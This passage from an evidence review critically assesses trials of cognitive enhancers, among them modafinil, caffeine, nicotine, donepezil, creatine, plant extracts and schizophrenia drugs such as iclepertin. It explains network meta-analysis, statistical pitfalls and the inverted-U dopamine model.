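Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues compared the two drugs in 32 employees of the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. On three separate nights, the volunteers took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo at midnight, after about 17 hours awake. Each took a different one each night, though two people missed the caffeine night. The blinding was better than in the Belgian trial, but the volunteers still guessed correctly which one they had taken 57% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

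From 2 a.m. onwards, volunteers had fewer lapses on either drug than on placebo. They also did a harder task, steering a dot with a joystick while watching for a rare shape. On this task the benefits didn't appear until 4 or 6 a.m., and caffeine never detectably improved the steering.

The two drugs had similar effects for the first six hours, but by 8 a.m. volunteers did better on the vigilance task and felt less sleepy with modafinil than with caffeine. This matches how long each drug stays in the body. Between 3 and 8 a.m. the median caffeine level in the volunteers' blood fell by more than a third, while the modafinil level was the same at the end as at the start.

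After longer sleep loss, modafinil may help working memory more than caffeine does, but the evidence is limited. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 14 men stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions. The men saw a series of shapes and judged whether each one matched the shape two places earlier. They did this once while rested and again at the end of the 36 hours, after two 200 mg doses of either modafinil or caffeine.

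| Accuracy | Rested, no drug | After 36 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil session | 89.8% | 94.1% |
| Caffeine session | 92.6% | 89.8% |

The change in accuracy differed significantly between the drugs (p = 0.026), and Shao and colleagues conclude that modafinil raised working memory above its rested level. However, the study had no placebo group. The men had done the task at least once before, so practice may explain the rise. They also took the rested test at 8 a.m. and the later one at 8 p.m., when people may be more alert.

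The comparison with caffeine is also weaker than it looks. The men happened to score 2.8 points lower before modafinil than before caffeine, which accounts for about 40% of the difference between the two changes in score. After sleep loss, they scored 4.3 points higher with modafinil than with caffeine, but this gap is less than two standard errors, whatever the correlation between each man's two scores. Scores after caffeine were also three times as spread out as when the men were rested, so a few very low scores may have pulled the average down.

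### Reasoning, judgement and skilled work

Wang and colleagues pooled seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived soldiers, sailors and air force staff, nearly all of them men. Most doses were between 200 and 400 mg. The average effects, compared with placebo, were:

| Type of task | SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and reactions | 0.73 (0.50 to 0.96) |
| Complex mental tasks | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.93) |
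| Military tasks, such as shooting and obstacle courses | 0.45 (0.19 to 0.71) |

These effects are sizeable, but they come from comparing sleepy people on caffeine with equally sleepy people on placebo, so they don't show how close anyone came to their rested performance.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Two of the seven trials each list 20 male special forces soldiers with the same average age and caffeine schedule, so they almost certainly describe the same men. Wang and colleagues also entered several scores from the same people as separate results. This may be why the vigilance results agree more closely than results from independent trials normally would.

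Judging by the measures listed for each trial, the 0.54 for complex tasks comes from only two trials, with 48 men in all. The measures include how long the men took to learn a sequence and to solve logical reasoning problems. So the figure mostly measures how fast sleepy people think, and much less whether they reach better conclusions. Wang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people had to keep their place in a series of steps. Caffeine improved their vigilance but did little for their memory of the procedure.

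In soldiers who had been awake for 22 hours, caffeine similarly restored the speed at which they engaged targets but not the precision of their shots.

The most relevant evidence on judgement comes from *Effect of pharmacological enhancement on the cognitive and clinical psychomotor performance* (2012), a trial with 39 male hospital doctors. After a night without sleep, 20 took 200 mg of modafinil and 19 took a placebo. They did tests between about 6 and 8 a.m. The doctors on modafinil solved working memory and planning problems more efficiently, made less impulsive decisions and redirected their attention more flexibly. The test statistics imply SMDs of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with an average of 0.12 for modafinil in rested people.

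The p-values for the four results in doctors ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. After a strict correction for just these four results, only the one for impulsive decisions would remain significant, so the large effects may be partly due to chance. The trial also had no rested comparison, so it can't show how much the doctors recovered. Colin Sugden, who led the trial, warned in Imperial College London's *Preliminary study examines effects of 'cognitive enhancement' drug on sleep-deprived doctors* (2011) that it is unclear how such tests relate to performance as a doctor.

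Modafinil did not improve the doctors' scores on a simulator for keyhole surgery. Caffeine may do slightly better. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Surgeons Dexterity*, a review, describes a trial that used the same simulator with 18 medical students. Without sleep, students on placebo took 41 seconds per task, compared with 35 when rested, and made 66 errors, compared with 59. With 150 mg of caffeine, the students' speed did not differ significantly from when they were rested, but they still made more errors. Because the trial was so small, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that their speed fully recovered.

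Ehlert and Wilson's 2021 review, *Stimulant use as a fatigue countermeasure in aviation*, judges modafinil and dextroamphetamine effective and the effects of caffeine unclear. Most of the trials in which modafinil helped pilots involved more than 40 hours without sleep, according to *Fatigue in Aviation*, so they provide little evidence about its effects during an ordinary night shift.

### Military and medical use

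French military doctors gave modafinil to pilots and mechanics during the 1991 Gulf War, a year before France approved it for narcolepsy. The air forces of the United States, India, Singapore and the Netherlands have since allowed it for tired pilots in certain situations. The Belgian trial was part of an effort to regulate its use in Belgium.

The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) describes the American rules as of May 2025. All the services allow selected aviators to take dextroamphetamine, and the Air Force also allows modafinil. A commander has to authorise the drug, and a military doctor prescribes a limited quantity, monitors the aviator and collects any leftover pills. Taking the drug is voluntary, and the services are supposed to try limiting duty hours and providing time for sleep first. The Federal Aviation Administration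 does not permit stimulants for commercial pilots.

American pilots received modafinil for long bombing missions against Iran in 2026, according to *유럽 영공 제한에 미군 장거리 비행 부담···조종사 각성제 의존*, an April report in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that cites The Times. Several European countries had restricted their airspace, which lengthened some round trips from about 10.5 to 18 hours.

Medical staff on night shifts rely mainly on caffeine. Wang and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that found caffeine can reduce errors among shift workers but found no evidence on whether it prevents injuries.

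### Repeated doses, naps and better rotas

A second or third dose can extend the benefit through a night. In overnight special forces exercises, repeated 200 mg doses of caffeine kept soldiers nearly as vigilant as they were after normal sleep, according to Wang and colleagues. The longest exercise lasted three nights, with up to four doses a night, but the soldiers could also sleep for four hours every afternoon, so it doesn't show how well caffeine works for someone who gets no sleep. Regular coffee drinkers may respond less, because the brain adapts to caffeine by making more adenosine receptors.

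*Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, a review of stimulant misuse, cites evidence that people's thinking still got worse over long periods without sleep, even with repeated doses of modafinil. Modafinil has a half-life of 12 to 15 hours, so about half of a midnight dose is still in the body at lunchtime, when a night worker may want to sleep. Studies disagree on whether this harms recovery sleep. The Belgian pilots reported no difference in their sleep the following night, but nobody measured it directly.

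None of the trials above compared a drug with a nap, so they can't show which works better. A good reason to prefer sleep is that it lowers sleep pressure, whereas caffeine only blocks part of its signal. The two can also work together, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining caffeine with short naps and task rotation.

The Belgian pilots' results on placebo give a rough idea of what better timing could achieve. By noon their average reaction time had fallen from 383 to 348 milliseconds, recovering about 60% of the speed they had lost since the previous morning. They had been free to nap since 8.30, and their body clocks had moved on to daytime. A rota that keeps demanding work out of the early morning could avoid some of the slowing.

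## Caffeine, nicotine, dementia drugs and supplements

Caffeine and nicotine make some rested people slightly faster and more alert, but little evidence suggests that either improves their reasoning. The evidence for dementia drugs, piracetam, creatine and plant extracts is even weaker, and much of it comes from trials with fewer than 100 people. Iclepertin, one of the most advanced drugs developed to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia, had no measurable benefit in trials with 1,835 patients.

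### Caffeine in rested people

Adenosine builds up during any normal day, so caffeine can block its effects even in people who have slept well. *A review of caffeine's effects on cognitive, physical and occupational performance* (McLellan, Caldwell and Lieberman, 2016) concludes that doses between about 40 and 300 mg improve alertness, vigilance and reaction time, but that the effects on memory, judgement and decision-making are less consistent. In the three-drug trial by Repantis and colleagues, 200 mg of caffeine shortened rested men's reaction times by only 3%.

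Some of caffeine's apparent benefit is relief from withdrawal. Researchers usually ask volunteers to avoid caffeine before a test, and regular coffee drinkers become sleepy and sluggish without it. A dose of caffeine then makes them perform better than they would on placebo, but not necessarily better than if they had never started drinking coffee.

In *Faster but not smarter*, Rogers, Heatherley and colleagues (2013) tested 212 people who regularly consumed moderate or large amounts of caffeine and 157 who consumed little or none. After a night without caffeine, the volunteers took 100 mg and later 150 mg, or a placebo both times. The regular consumers who got the placebo were sleepier by the afternoon and did worse on tests of reaction time and recognition memory. Caffeine reduced sleepiness and improved performance on these tests.

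Caffeine made people who normally had little of it less sleepy, but it did not improve their mental alertness or memory. Rogers and colleagues think anxiety and jitteriness offset the benefit of feeling less sleepy. Both groups tapped their fingers faster and reacted faster on caffeine. A daily coffee habit seems mostly to keep people at the level they would have had without it, apart from making them physically faster. However, people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and those who find that caffeine makes them anxious may avoid it.

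Trials in older people add little evidence about caffeine. *The effect of plant active substances on cognitive function* (Feng, Fan and Wei, 2026) found only two caffeine trials in healthy people over 50. One gave 39 people a single dose of 167 mg. The other gave 15 people 25 mg a day, less than most cups of tea contain, for five months.

Tea also contains the amino acid L-theanine, which supplement makers sell with caffeine on the theory that it calms people without making them drowsy. In *The combined effects of L-theanine and caffeine on cognitive performance and mood* (2008), Owen, Parnell and colleagues gave 27 people 50 mg of caffeine, the same dose with 100 mg of L-theanine, and a placebo, on different days. An hour after taking the combination, people switched their attention between tasks faster and more accurately than on placebo, and distracting information disrupted their memory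 less. Caffeine alone also improved accuracy on the switching task, but only at 90 minutes.

These results don't show that L-theanine adds much. The combination and caffeine alone each beat placebo on some measures at some times. Small real effects could produce this pattern, but so could chance when a trial measures several abilities twice. A trial directly comparing the combination with caffeine alone in a few hundred people would be much more informative.

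### Nicotine and withdrawal relief

Nicotine stimulates acetylcholine receptors, which makes nerve cells release more acetylcholine, dopamine and other messengers. Many smokers say it helps them concentrate. But smokers have trouble concentrating when they go without it, so withdrawal makes these reports even harder to interpret than similar reports about caffeine.

A smoker might normally score 100 on an attention test, 92 after a night without cigarettes and 100 again after nicotine. A trial that tests this person in the morning would record an eight-point gain over placebo, although the nicotine only relieved withdrawal. Green, O'Shea and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory, randomised, crossover study to investigate the effect of nicotine*, tested smokers with an e-cigarette after a period of abstinence. This design can show whether e-cigarettes relieve withdrawal, which matters to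 the researchers' employer, British American Tobacco, but it can't show whether nicotine improves performance beyond a smoker's normal level.

*Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (Heishman, Kleykamp and Singleton, 2010) pooled 41 double-blind studies of healthy adults. To try to exclude withdrawal relief, it included only nonsmokers and smokers who had used tobacco within the previous two hours. The table shows the average effects, with positive numbers meaning better performance on nicotine.

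| Ability | Participants | SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine movements, such as finger tapping | 294 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.31) |
| Staying alert, accuracy | 207 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) |
| Staying alert, speed | 311 | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.52) |
| Directing attention, accuracy | 78 | 0.13 (−0.41 to 0.67) |
| Directing attention, speed | 187 | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.44) |
| Memory after less than 3 minutes | 199 | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.71) |
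| Memory after 10 minutes or more | 436 | 0.17 (−0.13 to 0.47) |
| Working memory, accuracy | 155 | −0.11 (−0.46 to 0.24) |
| Working memory, speed | 281 | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.53) |

Nicotine appears to improve alertness about as much as methylphenidate improves sustained attention. Its effects on working memory are less impressive, because people answered faster but no more accurately. Accuracy fell in five of the seven experiments that measured both speed and accuracy, and the two with the largest gains in speed (0.88 and 1.05) also had the largest losses of accuracy (0.72 and 1.07). At least in those two, people may have been trading accuracy for speed.

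The results for memory are also uncertain. In the largest experiment, with about 130 nonsmokers, nicotine worsened word recognition (−0.26). None of the others had more than 48 participants. When a study tried several doses, Heishman and colleagues used the dose with the largest effect in either direction, so they probably exaggerated losses as well as gains. They also had to leave out results reported without usable statistics, some of which showed no effect.

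Withdrawal may begin within two hours. Some studies have found that smokers' performance starts to fall between 30 minutes and two hours after their last cigarette, and 13 of the 19 experiments with smokers made them wait one or two hours. The nonsmokers' results are therefore more reliable. On nicotine, they responded faster on tests of alertness (0.39) and working memory (0.31). The gains in accuracy on alertness tests (0.21) and in short-term memory (0.43) just missed significance, and there was no gain in longer-term memory (−0.04).

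A more recent review, *A new framework for nicotinic receptor-targeted therapeutic strategies*, similarly reports that nicotine patches improve attention and alertness in healthy nonsmokers, but not memory. Heishman and colleagues could not average results for reasoning, arithmetic or complex thinking because there were too few studies.

These single-session experiments also don't show what happens to someone who takes nicotine every day. GMJ News' *Over 100 Trials on Nicotine and Cognition Show Limited Evidence* (2026) found no controlled trial in which healthy people took nicotine long-term to help them concentrate. If daily users adapt to the drug as smokers do, they could lose the early gain and need nicotine just to perform normally.

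The longest trial, MIND, tested nicotine patches for two years in people with mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable loss of memory that falls short of dementia. *Nicotine treatment of mild cognitive impairment* reports that in an earlier six-month pilot with 74 such people, the patches improved attention, the main cognitive outcome, and also memory, though clinicians saw no significant overall improvement. In the larger MIND trial, the patches did not slow memory loss compared with placebo, according to first results described by Mohta (2026) in *MAHA-linked trend promotes nicotine as an anti-dementia ‘hack’*. Paul Newhouse, who led the pilot, told Medical Xpress in *Study finds nicotine patches may help improve memory loss in older adults* (2012) that nicotine does little for memory and attention in the normal population.

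### Donepezil and other dementia drugs

Donepezil slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, which Alzheimer's disease depletes. The case for healthy people taking it relies heavily on one small trial with pilots.

*Donepezil and flight simulator performance* (Yesavage, Mumenthaler and colleagues, 2002) tested 18 licensed pilots with an average age of 52. The pilots learned complex tasks in a flight simulator, then took either 5 mg of donepezil a day or a placebo for 30 days. When they returned to the simulator, the donepezil group had kept their skills better than the placebo group (p < 0.05).

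Flying a simulator is much closer to real work than recalling a list, which makes this result attractive, but the trial had only nine pilots in each group. The standard error of a simple comparison is therefore about 0.47 standard deviations, so only a difference of about 1.0 or more would be significant. If donepezil's true effect were 0.3, a trial of this size would detect it less than one time in ten, and would then overstate it at least threefold. Also, if the pilots' acetylcholine signalling had already weakened a little by their fifties, the drug may have restored something that a 25-year-old still has.

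Later trials have not confirmed this success. In *Donepezil impairs memory in healthy older subjects*, Balsters and colleagues (2011) tested people before and after four weeks of treatment. The placebo group improved and the donepezil group did not, so the drug may have interfered with learning from practice. A 2010 review by Repantis and two colleagues, *Acetylcholinesterase inhibitors and memantine for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals*, found no consistent evidence of enhancement from donepezil, related drugs or memantine, a dementia drug that partly blocks a receptor for the chemical messenger glutamate.

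A drug can help patients and still hinder healthy people. A healthy brain already regulates its acetylcholine, and extra stimulation could drown out useful signals or cause distracting side effects. But the trials are too small to show whether donepezil slightly helps or slightly harms a typical healthy adult.

### Piracetam and creatine

Piracetam, the original nootropic, has many proposed mechanisms. Schifano and colleagues list effects on ion channels, energy use in nerve cells and acetylcholine signalling, mostly seen in animals or cell samples, and call the acetylcholine evidence unreliable and contradictory. In some animal experiments, piracetam-like drugs stopped working when researchers blocked the adrenal glands, which is hard to explain if the drugs act directly on memory circuits.

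One of the few trials in healthy people is *Increase in the power of human memory in normal man through the use of drugs* (1976), by Dimond and Brouwers. Volunteers took 4.8 g of piracetam a day or a placebo and learned lists of words. The drug made no difference after seven days, but after 14 days the piracetam group learned significantly more. This is a single old result, and the trial tested for an effect twice.

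Roberts and colleagues found only one eligible study of piracetam and its relatives, but their review covered only single doses, and supporters of nootropics say that people must take them for weeks. The lack of evidence doesn't show that piracetam fails, because nobody has run a large enough trial to find out in the half century since its introduction.

Creatine has a clearer rationale and much better trials. Cells use a molecule called ATP as their immediate source of energy, and creatine helps them replenish it quickly. Athletes take creatine for strength, and it might also help the brain, which uses a lot of energy. People get some creatine from meat and fish, so researchers expected vegetarians to benefit most.

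In an early trial, reported in *Oral creatine monohydrate supplementation improves brain performance* (Rae and colleagues, 2003), 45 young vegetarians took 5 g of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. They did much better on creatine at repeating digits backwards and at Raven's matrices, a pattern test of reasoning (p < 0.0001 for both).

*The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler et al., 2023) repeated the test with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. The preregistered trial used the same dose, duration and two main tests. This time neither gain was significant (p = 0.06 for digits and 0.33 for Raven's matrices), and vegetarians did not benefit more than meat eaters. The published statistics imply SMDs of roughly 0.13 and 0.07, assuming people's scores on creatine and placebo correlated at 0.70. Eight further tests showed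 no sign of benefit.

Sandkühler and colleagues think creatine may have a small real effect, and their data are consistent with one. But people reported side effects about four times as often on creatine as on placebo, so some of them may have guessed what they were taking and tried harder. The effect was dramatic in a trial of 45 people but barely visible in one of 123, which is a good reason to be cautious about any supplement tested only in a small trial.

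### Plant extracts and how network meta-analysis ranks them

*Effects of natural extracts in cognitive function of healthy adults* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of American adults take supplements for brain health or mental flexibility. Ginkgo and bacopa, a plant from traditional Indian medicine, are among the best known. Supporters say that both protect cells from oxidative damage and that ginkgo also improves blood flow. Animal experiments suggest that bacopa may also affect acetylcholine.

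Wang, Deng and colleagues pooled 27 trials of 19 extracts and mixtures, with 2,334 people in total. They most recommend a combination of ginkgo and cistanche, a desert plant used in Chinese medicine. The root of *Polygala tenuifolia*, also used in Chinese medicine, ranked first for overall cognition. No trial had compared these treatments with each other, so the researchers ranked them using a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments indirectly through the placebo groups.

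If one trial finds that A beats placebo by 0.8, and another finds that B beats placebo by 0.5, the indirect estimate is that A beats B by 0.3. The uncertainty from both trials carries over:

standard error of A versus B = √(SE of A² + SE of B²)

Polygala's effect on overall cognition was 1.28 (0.69 to 1.88), and the cistanche–ginkgo mixture's was 0.84 (0.42 to 1.27). These intervals imply standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.22. The effects differ by 0.44, with a standard error of √(0.30² + 0.22²), or about 0.37. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.29 to 1.17, which includes zero, so the mixture could be the more effective treatment.

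To turn such estimates into a ranking, a computer draws a plausible true effect for every treatment, in line with its estimate and uncertainty, and sorts them from best to worst. It does this thousands of times (here 10,000) and works out each treatment's average rank. Reviewers then usually report a score called SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve:

SUCRA = (number of treatments − average rank) / (number of treatments − 1)

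Scores range from 0% for a treatment that always comes last to 100% for one that always comes first. Polygala scored 95.9% among nine options, including placebo, so its average rank was 1.3. The calculation doesn't adjust for trials with poor blinding, a placebo group that did badly by chance or a test that suited the treatment, so this high score doesn't make it nearly certain that polygala works best.

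Polygala's result comes from one trial of 53 people with an average age in the late sixties. They gained only 0.18 on memory and 0.26 on executive functions, and neither gain was significant. If Polygala really improved overall cognition by more than a standard deviation, those gains should have been larger.

Picking the best result from a long list also inflates its apparent effect. If 19 useless extracts were each tested in a single trial with 25 people per group, each result would have a standard error of 0.28, and the best of the 19 would show an SMD of about 0.5 on average, by luck alone. This kind of luck can't explain the SMD of 1.28, which is more than four standard errors from zero, but it could explain a good part of many smaller "significant" effects.

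The cistanche–ginkgo mixture's place is also based on one trial, with 100 people. The mixture improved memory by 0.87, while ginkgo alone had an average effect of zero (−0.27 to 0.28) across four trials with about 540 people. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest that the two plants work better together, which is possible, but no trial has compared the mixture with either plant alone. They also give an "optimal" dose of the mixture, although their review includes only one dose.

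Indirect comparison works only if the trials are similar enough that people in one could have taken part in another, a condition reviewers call transitivity. In this network, one trial recruited people aged about 18 and another recruited people in their seventies, and treatments lasted from two hours to 96 weeks. An extract tested in older people may rank higher because they had more room to improve. Reviewers can sometimes detect such problems by checking whether direct and indirect comparisons agree, but almost no such checks were possible here because every trial used a placebo and none compared two different extracts.

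A second network meta-analysis, published ten months later, put different treatments at the top. Feng and colleagues pooled 25 trials with 1,861 healthy older adults. Raisins ranked first for learning and memory, with a SUCRA of 95.1%, based on a trial in which 40 people ate 50 g a day for six months and knew what they were eating. Tart cherry juice ranked second, up from fifth for memory in the earlier review, although both reviews used the same 37-person trial of the juice. A treatment's rank depends on which other treatments a review includes, so it can rise without any new evidence about that treatment.

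Bacopa did poorly in the 2025 review, with an effect on memory of 0.17 (−0.52 to 0.86) from one trial of 48 people. But Wang, Deng and colleagues did not include a larger trial of the same dose, which Feng and colleagues found. In that trial, reported in *Does Bacopa monnieri improve memory performance in older persons?* (2010), Morgan and Stevens recruited 98 people over 55. Those who took bacopa for 12 weeks got better at learning and recalling a word list. Bacopa therefore has somewhat better support than its rank suggests, at least for memory in older people, but two trials of this size leave its effect very uncertain.

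Commercial products often mix many ingredients, and companies rarely test the whole mixture. *Effect of a Plant-Based Nootropic Supplement on Perceptual Decision-Making* (O'Reilly, Bolam and colleagues, 2025) tested one such mixture, Mind Lab Pro. Healthy adults took it or a placebo for 60 days. Before and after, they saw hundreds of blurred images for a twentieth of a second each and decided whether each showed a face or a car. The supplement improved neither their accuracy nor their speed.

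O'Reilly and colleagues did find changes in electrical recordings of brain activity, which they interpret as better cohesion between brain networks. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because their algorithm searched for the combinations of electrodes that differed most between the two groups after treatment, so it was bound to find some. They adjusted for recordings made before treatment, but that doesn't remove the effect of the search. The participants took the lowest dose that the manufacturer recommends. They also did a working memory task, which the paper does not analyse. A test of split-second judgements might not detect a slow-acting benefit for memory or learning.

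### Drugs for cognition in schizophrenia

A drug that improves thinking in general would probably appear first as a treatment for patients. People with schizophrenia often have serious problems with memory, attention and planning, which antipsychotic drugs barely improve. Companies have spent two decades looking for a treatment. Regulators have said they would consider approving a drug for these problems alone, but they have not yet approved any.

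*Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (Peyrovian, Palaniyappan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 290 registered drug trials that measured patients' cognition. Of these, 57 (about a fifth) reported a benefit, 100 reported none and four reported harm. The rest had no results available, in some cases because they were still running. Among trials with known results, about 35% reported a benefit.

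That figure overstates how well the drugs work, because Peyrovian and colleagues counted a trial as positive if anything improved. They counted one trial of the antibiotic minocycline because working memory improved, although the patients' overall score did not change. They also counted a trial of ABT-126, a drug that stimulates one of the receptors that nicotine acts on, because nonsmokers improved, although smokers did not. The standard test battery covers seven abilities, so a drug with no effect has about a 16% chance of showing a significant gain on at least one of them, if the results are independent. Testing several doses, times and subgroups would increase that chance. Some of the 57 benefits may be real, but a large share are probably due to chance.

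Iclepertin was one of the most promising candidates. Learning depends partly on NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate only when a helper molecule such as glycine is also present. According to one theory, these receptors are underactive in schizophrenia. Iclepertin blocks the transporter that removes glycine from the synapse, which should leave more glycine there to help the receptors respond.

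In a phase 2 trial, the stage at which companies look for signs that a drug works, 509 patients took one of four doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Two of the doses significantly improved the overall score (p = 0.01 and 0.03). The trial had more participants than all ten amphetamine studies that Roberts and colleagues pooled.

The manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, then ran three phase 3 trials, large tests meant to confirm the benefit, and announced in January 2025 that all three had failed. Psychiatric Times' *Iclepertin Found Ineffective in Treating Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* (2025) gives the full results, from 1,835 patients in 41 countries. After 26 weeks, the average score had risen by 2.29 points on iclepertin and 2.17 on placebo, a difference of 0.13 (p = 0.63).

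Ten points on this scale equal one standard deviation among healthy people, so the difference is an SMD of about 0.01. *Emerging non-D2 receptor-based therapies for schizophrenia* (2026) reports a confidence interval for the difference of −0.40 to 0.65 points, and even the upper end is an SMD of only 0.065. Many enhancement trials that report "no effect" could have missed a moderate one, but this programme ruled out all but a trivial benefit for the average patient at that dose. Patients on placebo kept improving between weeks 12 and 26, probably because they were getting used to the tests.

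### Other candidates in 2025 and 2026

Luvadaxistat acts on the same receptors as iclepertin, but by slowing the breakdown of a different helper molecule. In a phase 2 trial with 256 patients, only the lowest of three doses improved cognition. *Therapeutic potential of D-amino acid oxidase inhibitors for cognitive impairment* interprets this as an inverted U, in which a low dose helps and higher doses do not. But one good result among three doses could also be due to chance, and a later trial did not reproduce it. The company stopped development in September 2024.

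Xanomeline–trospium is the most interesting remaining candidate. Xanomeline stimulates muscarinic receptors, a different family of acetylcholine receptors from those nicotine acts on, and trospium blocks its side effects outside the brain. American regulators approved the combination for schizophrenia in September 2024, but not for cognition. Two of its trials also gave patients cognitive tests. *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia* reports only a trend towards improvement among all patients. Those who had scored at least one standard deviation below healthy people gained 0.52 compared with placebo, and those at least 1.5 standard deviations below gained 0.81.

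These effects are large and had little to do with whether patients' other symptoms improved. However, they come from subgroup analyses of five-week trials that tested something else, so they need a trial of their own. Even if they held up, they would be weak support for enhancement. About half of the patients started with normal scores, and these patients probably gained little or nothing, since the whole group showed only a trend.

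Other recent trials tested whether drugs could slow memory loss in older people. Semaglutide, a diabetes drug, did not slow early Alzheimer's disease in two trials with a total of 3,808 people, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Results of EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials show no effect of oral semaglutide* (2025). A pilot trial of low-dose lithium in people with mild cognitive impairment missed all of its main targets after two years. Practical Neurology's *Pilot Study Investigates Low-Dose Lithium for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that lithium may have slowed the decline in verbal memory, but a larger trial would need to confirm this. Even if these drugs had slowed disease, that would have told us little about whether they can improve a healthy brain.

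### What the failures imply for healthy people

Patients with impaired cognition have more room to improve than healthy volunteers, and companies have tested drugs on them in far larger trials. If a drug can't raise their scores, it seems unlikely to raise a healthy person's. The failures also show that a plausible mechanism, success in animals and a good early trial are weak evidence that a drug will work. Iclepertin had all three and still failed, and most supplements have less evidence behind them.

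A drug that fails in patients could still help healthy people, because some of these drugs aim to correct a fault that healthy people don't have. Boosting a normal receptor may have a different effect from boosting an underactive one. Patients also take other drugs that could mask a benefit. Everyone in the iclepertin trials took antipsychotics, most of which block dopamine receptors. A fifth took sedatives such as benzodiazepines, and 15% took anticholinergics, which block acetylcholine and can impair memory.

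A few trials have tested both patients and healthy people. In a 60-person trial that Peyrovian and colleagues list, a nicotine patch made both groups respond faster and more consistently on an attention test, but it reduced impulsive errors more in the patients. This fits the idea that a drug can help everyone a little and impaired people more. But this is one small trial, and it measured attention, where nicotine already had its best results.

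Larger trials of this kind in healthy people would be the obvious next step, but companies have little reason to pay for them. Regulators approve drugs to treat illnesses, so showing a modest gain in healthy adults would not get a drug approved. Supplement makers can sell their products without such evidence, which may be why so many plant extracts have only one small trial.

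## Why the gains are limited: dose, brain chemistry and evolution

Three claims could each help explain why enhancers do so little for healthy, rested people. Too much of a brain chemical such as dopamine may harm performance. People who already perform well may have less to gain. And evolution may have left few easy improvements for a drug to make. Each claim has some support and could be true without the others, but none shows that human thinking has a fixed limit.

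### The inverted U

In an inverted U, performance rises with the level of a brain chemical up to an optimum and falls beyond it. Here is a simple version, with the optimum at a level of 1:

performance = 1 − (level − 1)²

Suppose a drug adds 0.4 to everyone's level:

| Level without the drug | Performance without the drug | Level on the drug | Performance on the drug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
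| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.91 | −0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.19 | −0.56 |

The same dose helps the person at 0.5 and harms the person at 0.9. In this model, a drug helps only if it adds less than twice the person's shortfall from the optimum. The person at 0.9 could benefit from a much smaller dose, but would gain at most 0.01.

The people at 0.5 and 1.5 do equally badly without the drug, but one has too little of the chemical and the other has too much. An inverted U therefore does not by itself mean that weak performers gain the most. To predict who will benefit, we need to know people's levels as well as their test scores.

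A small average effect can also hide large individual ones. If half the people in a trial started at 0.5 and half at 1.1, one half would gain 0.24 and the other would lose 0.24, so the average change would be zero.

These numbers are invented, but even with more realistic versions of the model, we can always explain a drug's benefit by saying that the person started below the optimum, and its harm by saying that they started above it. The theory therefore makes a testable prediction only if researchers estimate people's levels before giving them the drug.

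Too much dopamine may do harm by disrupting the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that keeps goals and information in mind. A moderate amount of dopamine there helps monkeys with working memory. But according to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, a 2021 review, stimulating one type of dopamine receptor too strongly dampens activity in this region and blocks new input. The animals then keep repeating a response when they should change it.

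The best dopamine level probably also depends on the task. *Cognitive Reserve?* (2024) describes a model by the neuroscientist Roshan Cools in which dopamine in the prefrontal cortex helps people hold on to a goal and ignore distractions. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, it helps them replace the goal when something new comes up. A drug that raises dopamine in both places could help with one kind of task and hinder another.

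### What dose studies can show

A direct test of the inverted U would give the same people a placebo and several doses, because two doses are not enough. For the person at 0.5 in the model, adding either 0.4 or 0.6 raises performance to 0.99, so the benefit would seem to level off. The test would show the decline only if it included larger doses, since performance falls to 0.91 when the drug adds 0.8 and to 0.75 when it adds 1.0.

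The human evidence on dose is weak. Modafinil's average effect did not differ between 100 and 200 mg, which fits either a plateau or the top of an inverted U. Low doses did better than high ones in the stimulant trials of delayed memory and in the phase 2 trial of luvadaxistat, but for the reasons given earlier, neither result is strong evidence for an inverted U.

### Gene variants that affect dopamine

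Researchers can use genes to estimate where people are on the curve without relying on their test scores. The COMT enzyme breaks down dopamine and matters most in the prefrontal cortex. Val, a common variant of the COMT gene, produces a more active enzyme than the Met variant. People with two Val copies should therefore have less dopamine in the prefrontal cortex than people with two Met copies.

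*COMT Val158Met Genotype Determines the Direction of Cognitive Effects* (Farrell, Tunbridge and colleagues, 2012) tested this with tolcapone, a Parkinson's drug that blocks the enzyme. Thirty-three men with two Val copies and 34 with two Met copies each took either 200 mg of tolcapone or a placebo. Sixty of them then did a working memory test, watching a stream of digits and pressing a button for the digit shown two places earlier.

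On placebo, the Met men did better (p = 0.006). On tolcapone, the Val men did better (p = 0.022), because the drug improved their scores and worsened those of the Met men. This pattern would follow from the inverted U if the Val men start below the optimum and the Met men start near it. The men's expectations probably don't explain it, since 30 of the 33 men who took tolcapone thought they had taken the placebo.

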